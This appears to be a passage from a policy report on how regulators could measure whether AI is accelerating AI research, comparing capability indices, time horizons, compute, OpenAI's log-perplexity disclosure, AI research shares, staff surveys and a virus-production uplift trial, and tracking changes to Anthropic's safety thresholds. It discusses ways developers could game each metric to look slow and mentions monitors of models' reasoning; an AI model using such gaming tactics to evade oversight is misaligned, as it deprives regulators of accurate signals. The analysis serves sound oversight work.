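The slope can also change because a different company takes the lead. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026 that the frontier's slope roughly doubled in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But this was mostly a speed-up at OpenAI, and Anthropic's own slope didn't double until late 2025. People have attributed Anthropic's later speed-up to AI agents helping with research. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't be the same change in training methods, reaching Anthropic a year later. METR estimates that AI could account for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Regulators can't tell from the slope alone which explanation is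 right, because both predict the same bend in the line.

Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the choice of benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived in three of its four metrics. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, showed none. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If that is right, part of the acceleration in the other three metrics reflects companies training for the kind of task those metrics cover.

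An ECI point also has no natural size. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in ability as the step from 115 to 130. In the formula above, a model whose score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88% has made two equal steps in *C*, because the formula defines them as equal. A claim that progress has doubled therefore depends on this scale, and another equally reasonable scale could turn a bend in the trend into a straight line.

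### Doubling times

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time, has a more intuitive unit. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) in a year.

METR originally estimated the doubling time at about seven months. Its January 2026 update put it at 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates are longer. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, and in June Anthropic estimated roughly four months. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical starting horizon of 12 hours.

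| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| 4 months | 8× | 96 hours | 768 hours |
| 89 days | 17× | 206 hours | about 3,500 hours |

The doubling times in the last two rows differ by only about a month. After two years, though, the four-month rate leads to tasks that take about 19 weeks, and the 89-day rate to tasks that take about 20 months, assuming 40-hour work weeks. A company or regulator that plans its precautions around one rate could be badly wrong if the other turns out to be correct.

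Errors in the horizons themselves matter less, provided that they affect all models equally. If every horizon is 30% too high, the doubling time stays the same, but if only the newest one is 30% too high and the series covers a single year, the 17-fold growth is really 13-fold. The bigger practical problem is that METR cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it cannot update the trend for the best models, whose pace matters most.

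The faster rate may also have been temporary. A LessWrong post, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, attributes it to companies scaling up reinforcement learning until it used nearly as much compute as pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Once both used the same amount, the extra growth would stop, after moving the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The later readings only partly fit this explanation, since doubling every four months is slower than doubling every 89 days but still much faster than doubling every seven months.

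The ECI offers a rough cross-check on doubling times. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon in METR's sample. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days and 16.4 points means one every 111 days. A doubling every 89 days would need about 20 points a year. The index therefore supports the four-month readings, but it isn't independent evidence, because both measures rely on short, self-contained tasks that a computer can score. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, a shared artefact of this kind could have produced the 2024 acceleration in both.

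Naam's own objection is that neither measure describes real work. He used data that OpenAI and Google have released about their staff's use of AI to calculate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. This was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he adjusted the results in the agents' favour to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

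The difference in growth is a more serious challenge than the difference in length, because a measure can get the level wrong and still get the growth rate right. But the difference in growth was observed over only a few months, and researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they delegate harder work as the agents improve, the success rate understates progress.

### Compute and compute efficiency

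Training compute can show how much of an improvement came from using more computation, but not how good a model is. Microsoft has disclosed unusually specific figures for its base model MAI-Base-2. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), it trained the model on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, or 14.6 million chip-hours. To convert this into a number of calculations, an outsider must also know the chips' speed in the number format Microsoft used and their utilisation, the share of top speed they reached in practice. The run would involve 50% more calculations at 45% utilisation than at 30%.

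Companies would find it hard to hide large amounts of compute from a regulator, because suppliers invoice them for chips, electricity and cloud services. They could more easily misdescribe what they used the compute for. The total for the final training run also excludes earlier experiments, which are the part of research that AI agents would speed up.

Compute efficiency measures how much less compute a company needs for the same result. Multiplying it by physical compute gives effective compute. In a hypothetical example, if a company uses four times as much compute as last year and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. A cap on physical compute would not affect the threefold gain in efficiency. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, who said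 that such efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

Efficiency is hard to measure from outside a company. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that pretraining its model was 4 to 12 times as efficient as pretraining DeepSeek V4 Pro Base. The range is wide, and Microsoft chose the comparison. A better test would be to train models on the same data with last year's method and this year's, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result. This would be extremely expensive at full scale, and a small-scale test could miss improvements that appear only in large models.

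### OpenAI's disclosure

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the measure his company had used internally for years. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of its base models, meaning models after pretraining and before the later training that turns them into products. Log-perplexity is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text that the developer kept out of training. If the model gave the *n* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

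log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that gives the right token a 50% chance the first time and a 25% chance the second time has a log-perplexity of 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.8, so the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

The main series runs from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure.

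| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed at about this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of written reasoning |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Unreleased model | 0.732 | 2.1 | |

The differences look tiny because they are averages over every token, and most tokens in a program are easy to guess. A better model improves mainly on the hard ones. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which ones.

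METR fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. The change matters for anyone planning precautions, because log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

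Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a "concrete milestone". The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of such a milestone, a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, he thinks a rapid succession of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and that AI's help with safety research probably won't be enough for that research to keep up.

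The proposal sets no initial limit and no date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). It also doesn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it (Reuters, cited in International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). For now, a regulator could use the measure but not enforce a limit.

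### Does log-perplexity measure the right thing?

The most damaging objection is that log-perplexity covers only pretraining, and OpenAI's own series supports this objection. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which greatly improved performance in mathematics and programming. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that written reasoning greatly increases capabilities without reducing perplexity. A regulator who tracked only this measure would have concluded that capabilities improved very little between 2023 and late 2025.

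The ECI shows almost the opposite pattern to log-perplexity. It began rising faster in 2024, when log-perplexity was nearly flat. Recently, log-perplexity has fallen seven times as fast as before, while OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. Both measures can be correct, because the ECI scores finished models and log-perplexity scores base models. But a company that promises not to double its pace must say which measure it means. A limit on log-perplexity alone would also let a company keep improving an existing base model through reinforcement learning.

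Comparisons between companies are difficult because each divides text into tokens in its own way. A model that reads text in long tokens makes fewer predictions, and each is harder. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, proposes reporting the error per byte of text, a byte being roughly one character of English or code. The conversion is simple:

bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2)

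Suppose that two companies test their models on the same million bytes of code. Company A's tokenizer, the software that divides the text into tokens, produces 250,000 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token. Company B's tokenizer produces 200,000 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.95 per token. Company B has the better predictor despite its worse score per token, because its total error is lower. Its total is 200,000 × 0.95 = 190,000, or 0.274 bits per byte, while Company A's is 250,000 × 0.80 = 200,000, or 0.289 bits per byte. Under a limit on log-perplexity per token, Company B could also have used its longer tokens to stay on the permitted side.

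The same problem may affect OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a new tokenizer that the company introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on this text, to use an invented figure, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and the series would understate progress in the slow period by 0.05. Correcting for that over roughly three years would raise the early rate from 0.022 to roughly 0.037 a year. The later rate would still be about four times as high, so a tokenizer change of this size would explain only part of the measured acceleration.

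Converting to bytes does not help if the companies use different texts. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected in *Paloma* to the common practice of reporting perplexity on a single held-out text, because any such text mixes several kinds of language. They built a benchmark that measures perplexity on 546 kinds. OpenAI's text is a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times. A company that added more code to its training data would improve on this text faster than on medicine or law, and one that added more medical papers might hardly improve on it.

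Microsoft has made the only clean comparison so far. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokenizer, and reported a result of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other companies don't have that access, and OpenAI can't give everyone its private code. A regulator could solve this by keeping a secret collection of texts from many fields and supervising each company as it runs its models on them. The texts would have to be new enough that no company had trained on them.

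The small size of OpenAI's test set is a weaker objection. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. If the error on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 (an invented figure), the standard error of a score is 0.015 with 10,000 independent tokens and 0.0015 with a million. Chance could hardly explain a fall of 0.15 from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 even with the smaller set, especially since every model predicts the same text. A small set could still be unrepresentative, and adding more tokens of the same kind would not fix that.

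The size of a drop in log-perplexity is hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest possible score. Even a perfect model could not predict everything that comes next in a program. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 8% of the total error, but it removes 13% of the removable error if the floor is 0.30 and 38% if the floor is 0.60. Near the floor, the curve would flatten even as each small drop removed a larger share of the remaining removable error, so a slowdown in log-perplexity is not enough by itself to be reassuring.

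The steep part of the curve also doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, in a footnote described by The Free Press Journal, though it says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a more detailed explanation based on research and compute. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and it then had plenty of unused compute for larger runs. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, which seems right. To test it, an outsider would need the training compute for each of the 13 models. If the bend disappears when log-perplexity is plotted against compute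 instead of time, the improvement came mostly from using more compute.

Despite these faults, log-perplexity has practical advantages over benchmarks. It takes very little compute to calculate, developers can track it while a model is still training, and it can still show improvement after models answer every benchmark question correctly. A low score does not prove that a model is accurate, an objection PYMNTS attributes to Google DeepMind researchers. That is a good reason not to use the measure to decide whether a model is safe to release, but it matters little for judging whether pretraining is speeding up.

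### How much of the research AI does

Outputs alone can't show what caused an acceleration, so developers have begun to measure how much of the development work AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, estimates that the share of the company's AI research and development led by Claude under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the index.

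This is a weakness, since a model might overrate work by models like itself. But the February figure limits how much of the rise this could explain. The index was under 1% that month, which would have been impossible if the rater had wrongly credited Claude with, say, 10% of the work that people led. A biased rater could produce the rise only if something else changed, such as the version of the rating model or the records it read. Newer agents write more of those records and may describe their own part more generously. Anthropic could check by having its August rater score the February records again, and by asking people to rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings.

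Even an accurate AI share would be easy to misread. If Claude did 26% of the necessary work instantly and nothing else changed, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, and research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half the work. The share can also rise without any increase in useful output. For example, a team's AI share would be 26% if it did 100 units of work itself and Claude added 35 that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. On the other hand, the index leaves out the help Claude gives on work that people lead, which could be substantial.

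OpenAI reports how often its agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

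A change in the mix of tasks could shift the overall success rate a lot, because success varies so much between tasks. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring went from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without the agents improving at either. An outsider could remove this effect by holding the mix of tasks constant, but would need the success rate for each kind of task in each month.

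Usage figures are easier to collect but less informative. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Agent time per researcher reached 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. A company could produce the same growth by letting agents run needlessly, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* rightly cautions that such activity does not establish that science is moving faster. OpenAI similarly said in the first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from rising as fast as these metrics.

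In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes how bottlenecks could interrupt a feedback loop in which better models supply more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces better models. More labour might not increase total effort because researchers also need compute for experiments. Ten times as many ideas are of limited use to a company that can test only twice as many. Davidson thinks the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic already rules out the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck, but that compute could still become the constraint later. Measures of AI's share of the work cover only the supply of labour, so they would keep rising even if progress stalled.

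### Surveys and trials

A company can also ask its researchers how much AI helps them. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. The first answer implies that a team of six with agents is worth about as much as a team of ten without them, and therefore that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

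These questions are better than asking people how much faster they feel, because respondents have to compare the gain with something valuable, although nobody had to give up any colleagues in practice. A gain in labour productivity also overstates the gain in progress. If progress depends on labour and compute with exponents of 0.4 and 0.6 (invented for illustration), making labour 1.7 times as productive speeds up progress by only about 24%.

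OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its models. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea for both models. This may be the most informative question, since AI would have to come up with such ideas itself to stop depending on people, but memory and pride could easily affect the answers.

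Developers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work can be wrong. A 2025 randomised controlled trial by METR studied experienced open-source developers working on their own software projects. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR has since found that newer models do speed developers up. It also found that its trial no longer works well, because some developers expected AI to help and refused to take part or withheld certain tasks rather than risk working without it. Suppose that AI halves the time for half of all tasks and does nothing for the rest. If every task takes equally long without AI, the average saving is 25%. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI would speed up,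 the measured saving falls to 17%. Many developers now also run several agents at once, so the time one task takes is a poor measure of how much they finish in a day.

A developer could avoid the first problem by making participation a condition of the job and assigning access by team instead of by task. Some teams would then have to work without agents for weeks, so a company racing its competitors is unlikely to volunteer. METR is exploring less burdensome methods, such as using software to analyse the transcripts of coding agents and estimate the time saved. Any such method needs to include a check on the quality of the work, because when METR ran an agent on a few tasks from its 2025 trial, the code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a human review.

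### Comparing the measures

A regulator has to consider which way a company would want to distort each figure. Companies that sell coding agents benefit from showing that their own staff rely on the agents. If regulators limited the pace of development, the same companies would want their progress to look slow, so a measure that seems trustworthy today could become unreliable once a limit depends on it.

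The best inexpensive combination is log-perplexity per byte on a secret text, ECI scores for finished models, and compute records, all covering unreleased models too. Together they would show whether base models and finished products are improving faster than before, and whether the company simply used more compute. The share of work that AI does would then help explain any acceleration that extra compute does not. The table assumes that the company wants to appear slow.

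| Measure | Cost | Ease of gaming | Comparability between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the ECI | Low for released models, moderate for others | Easy: omit unreleased models or test them with weak elicitation | Good with the same benchmarks and harnesses |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | High: long tasks need skilled people to time them | Fairly easy: use weak elicitation | Good on shared tasks, but poor above 16 hours |
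| Training compute | Low for a regulator with access to records | Hard to hide the total, easier to mislabel its use | Good after conversion to calculations |
| Compute efficiency | High: someone must rerun old methods | Easy: choose a flattering comparison | Poor |
| Log-perplexity | Very low | Easy on the company's own text, harder on a secret one | Poor per token, good per byte on the same text |
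| Share of research that AI does | Moderate: raters must read many work records | Easy: change the definition of a task or of leading it | Poor |
| Staff surveys | Low | Easy: choose the questions and the sample | Poor |
| Controlled trials | High, and slow | Hard if an outsider assigns the tasks | Moderate, since staff and projects differ |

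## Baselines for judging a claim

In a trial in the summer of 2025, 5.2% of novices who could ask AI models for help completed the main laboratory steps for producing a virus, compared with 6.6% of novices who had only the internet. The first figure alone can't show whether the models are dangerous. If only 0.1% of novices had succeeded without AI, the same 5.2% would have meant that the models made success about 50 times as likely.

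A measurement supports a safety claim only when it can be compared with a reference case, or baseline. Regulators will mostly need four baselines: the performance of earlier models, the performance of skilled people, what the world would be like without the model, and the developer's earlier commitments. The same result can look harmless against one baseline and alarming against another, and at present the developer usually chooses which one to use.

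### Past performance

A developer that denies speeding up is comparing its pace with its own past. The comparison divides the slope of its models' scores after a chosen date by the slope before it, so the result depends on that date and on which models the company counts.

Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, and its first six models score 100, 104, 110, 112, 122 and 132 on some index. It has also finished but not released a seventh model, which scores 146. These numbers are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, each slope in the table is that of a straight line from the first model of its period to the last.

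| Break date | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope, released models | Ratio | Later slope with the unreleased model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 10 | 14.7 | 1.5 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Month 18 | 8 | 20 | 2.5 | 22.7 | 2.8 |
| Month 24 | 11 | 20 | 1.8 | 24 | 2.2 |

If outsiders see only the released models, they will find that the company doubled its pace only if they split the data at month 18. That month's model scored disappointingly low, and splitting there counts its score twice, because it flattens the earlier slope and steepens the later one. A company that wanted to look slow would split the data at month 12 and report a ratio of 1.5. If the unreleased model is included, a split at month 24 also gives a ratio above 2.

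Anthropic's real scores showed a similar effect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's ratio was 1.9, compared with 1.7 in an earlier system card, because METR included models that the company had not released. A regulator could require developers to name the break date before they have the scores, or to publish the ratio for every plausible date.

A ratio above 1 can also come from a single jump. If one new method adds ten points and progress then continues at the old rate, the later slope will look steep for a while even though the company isn't accelerating. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Distinguishing a jump from acceleration takes scores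 from several later models, and the developer has those scores first.

The earlier period may also be a poor guide to normal progress. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 could have been unusually slow, in which case part of any later acceleration would be a return to normal. A longer series would help, but older scores often come from older tests, and changing the test can by itself change the measured trend. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates covered mostly the same models.

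### Human performance

The accuracy of METR's time horizons depends on the human completion times used to calculate them. METR generally gives skilled people the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes 4 hours and another 16, the geometric mean is 8 hours (the square root of 4 × 16), while the ordinary average is 10.

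Counting only successful attempts can make a task look shorter than it is, because people who would have needed 30 hours may give up. But METR thinks its completion times are probably too long for a real expert, since its participants know much less about the project than someone who works on it every day. Nobody knows whether these two errors cancel out.

For some tasks, especially the longest, METR has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The previous suite had measured times for 6 of 14, so METR more than doubled the number of long tasks without timing more of them. The reason is probably cost, since having three people each attempt a 16-hour task takes 48 hours of skilled work, and some of the attempts may fail.

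The gap matters because the best models already complete most of the short tasks, so the long ones largely determine their horizons. Suppose an older model has a horizon of one hour, based on measured times, and a new model a year later has a horizon of 12 hours, based on estimates. The doubling time is then 102 days. If the long tasks actually take people half as long as the experts guessed, the new model's horizon is 6 hours and the doubling time is 141 days. If they take twice as long as guessed, the doubling time is 80 days. An error that affects only the long tasks would therefore look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

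A regulator must also ask which humans the claim refers to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. To test a claim about this threshold, a regulator would need to know what those employees produce in a year and what they cost. Data on METR's participants can't substitute for this information.

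Under the same policy, the question for novel chemical and biological weapons is whether a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Evaluators cannot time those specialists as they build a weapon, so they have to rely on substitutes such as expert judgement and tests of separate skills.

### The world without the model

Uplift is the difference a model makes to someone's chance of success. The best way to measure it is to randomly give some people access to the model and not others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

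The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, on tasks that model how someone would make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and an equipped laboratory, but no protocols. The main outcome, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

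With nine successes in total, the trial provided little evidence about the core sequence. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would probably have missed the effect. The other results mostly favoured AI. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though chance could plausibly explain that gap. In the detailed breakdown of the tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps.

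Hong and colleagues pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI moderately reducing the chance of success to AI slightly more than doubling it. The researchers chose this analysis after the planned one turned out to have too little statistical power, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

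The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices, say, five times as likely to succeed at such tasks, but it can't support the same claim about 2026 models. The models in the trial often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and newer models may not. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in handling equipment, where a better chatbot might add little. My guess is that uplift has risen, though the trial can't establish that. The trial also didn't cover experts or well-funded teams, so it provides little evidence about novel weapons.

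Better trials will struggle to keep up with new models. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that wet-lab studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish. It also says that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but that passing them isn't a strong argument that the risk is high either.

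The world without a model also changes as other models spread. Suppose each new model makes a dangerous task 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the model before it. Each developer could truthfully say that its release raises the success rate by only 30%, but after five releases the rate would be 3.7 times as high. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy avoids this problem in its threshold for novel weapons by suggesting a fixed comparison with a world that has access only to the best models of 2023. Regulators should want both a comparison with a fixed date and one with what is already available.

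### Acceleration without AI

Hong and colleagues could establish a baseline without AI models by blocking the models on 76 people's computers. Nobody can do this for a company's whole research programme. Anthropic, for example, has no identical company to compare it with, its rivals also use AI, and an experiment would have to last long enough for a difference to appear in the models the company builds. Even a team that stopped using AI tools would still benefit from code, data and ideas that AI had already helped to produce.

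A company's past pace is an imperfect substitute for the pace it would have today without AI, because compute, staff and the difficulty of the remaining problems have all changed. Suppose a company used to improve by 10 points a year. Without AI it would now improve by only 6, because the easy ideas have run out, and with AI it improves by 12. AI has doubled the company's pace, but an outsider who looks only at the trend will see an increase of 20%. The 10 and the 12 are measurements, but the 6 is an estimate that the company could change substantially by changing its assumptions about how fast ideas run out.

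The two comparisons can also lead to different verdicts under a safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defined "dramatic acceleration" as double the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. Read literally, that definition covers the company in the example, although a further condition about even greater acceleration to come leaves some room for argument. In July, Version 3.4 settled the matter by stating that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if AI were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

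Anthropic defines doubling as making two years of baseline progress in one year. If a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the efficiency, effective compute grows ninefold, and at double the pace it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

### Earlier commitments

When a developer says that it is following its safety policy, the baseline is a policy that the developer can rewrite. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, a model still had to be far enough below the policy's thresholds or have the required safeguards to be deployed, though the policy allowed interim measures if the company could not meet the requirements at once.

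Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model for safety reasons if Anthropic has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them.

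A company with a model above a threshold, inadequate safeguards and a careless rival close behind would have had to pause under the original Responsible Scaling Policy, but not under version 3.0. If it complied with whichever version was in force, it could truthfully say "we are following our Responsible Scaling Policy" in both cases.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, which weakened its case for action by others, and that governments had moved slowly. It also said one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for more capable models, citing a RAND report that found the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company told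 Business Insider it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. I think the argument about competition is reasonable, and Anthropic was more honest than if it had kept the old structure and filled in easy requirements. But the new commitments are harder to check, because they depend on what rivals have built and how safe it is. Anthropic admits in the policy that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

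The threshold for AI research changed even more often. The table follows it through Anthropic's log of versions and the policies themselves.

| Version | What would cross the threshold | Main baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Lower level: fully automating entry-level AI research. Higher level: dramatically accelerating effective scaling | A junior researcher; past progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Past progress |
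| 3.1 (April 2026) | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or double the pace expected without significant AI contributions | Human performance; the world without AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same replacement test, or double both that expected pace and the fastest extended progress seen without significant AI contributions | Human performance; the world without AI; past progress |

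Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Version 3.0 dropped the lower level, which concerned entry-level research, though it added a separate threshold for models with opportunities for sabotage. After that change, Anthropic could have truthfully said that a later model did not cross the threshold for AI research, even if that model could automate entry-level research.

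The July version made the threshold still harder to reach. In the invented series of scores above, with the break at month 18, the later slope is 2.5 times the earlier average but only 2.0 times the first three models' rate of 10 points a year. A company could therefore cross the threshold under the April wording and only just reach it under the July one. Anthropic explains that it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, which has been hard to define.

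The threshold could still be met after the rewriting. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had met the threshold in a stock-market filing on 10 November. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the July wording covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Readers who saw only the system card would have got the mistaken impression that the company had not met the threshold.

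### What to preserve now

Later comparisons will be possible only if someone keeps the tasks, the scoring rules, every human attempt with its time, and the software that ran the models. In January, METR moved from its own software to a system built by the UK AI Security Institute. It tested five models on both systems, and two of the models scored significantly higher on the old one. The estimated horizon of OpenAI's o3, for instance, was 94 minutes on the old software and 78 on the new. Without the old software, METR could have mistaken that gap for a change in the model.

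Old models are just as important. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, in part because some were no longer publicly available. Developers should keep the weights of every major model, including unreleased ones, along with the settings used to test it. A regulator could hold a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. It wouldn't need to hold the weights themselves, which thieves would be tempted to steal.

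Researchers could also use stored models to repeat the biology trial with three groups: one with only the internet, one with a mid-2025 model, and one with a current model. That would separate the effect of better models from differences between the participants in the two trials.

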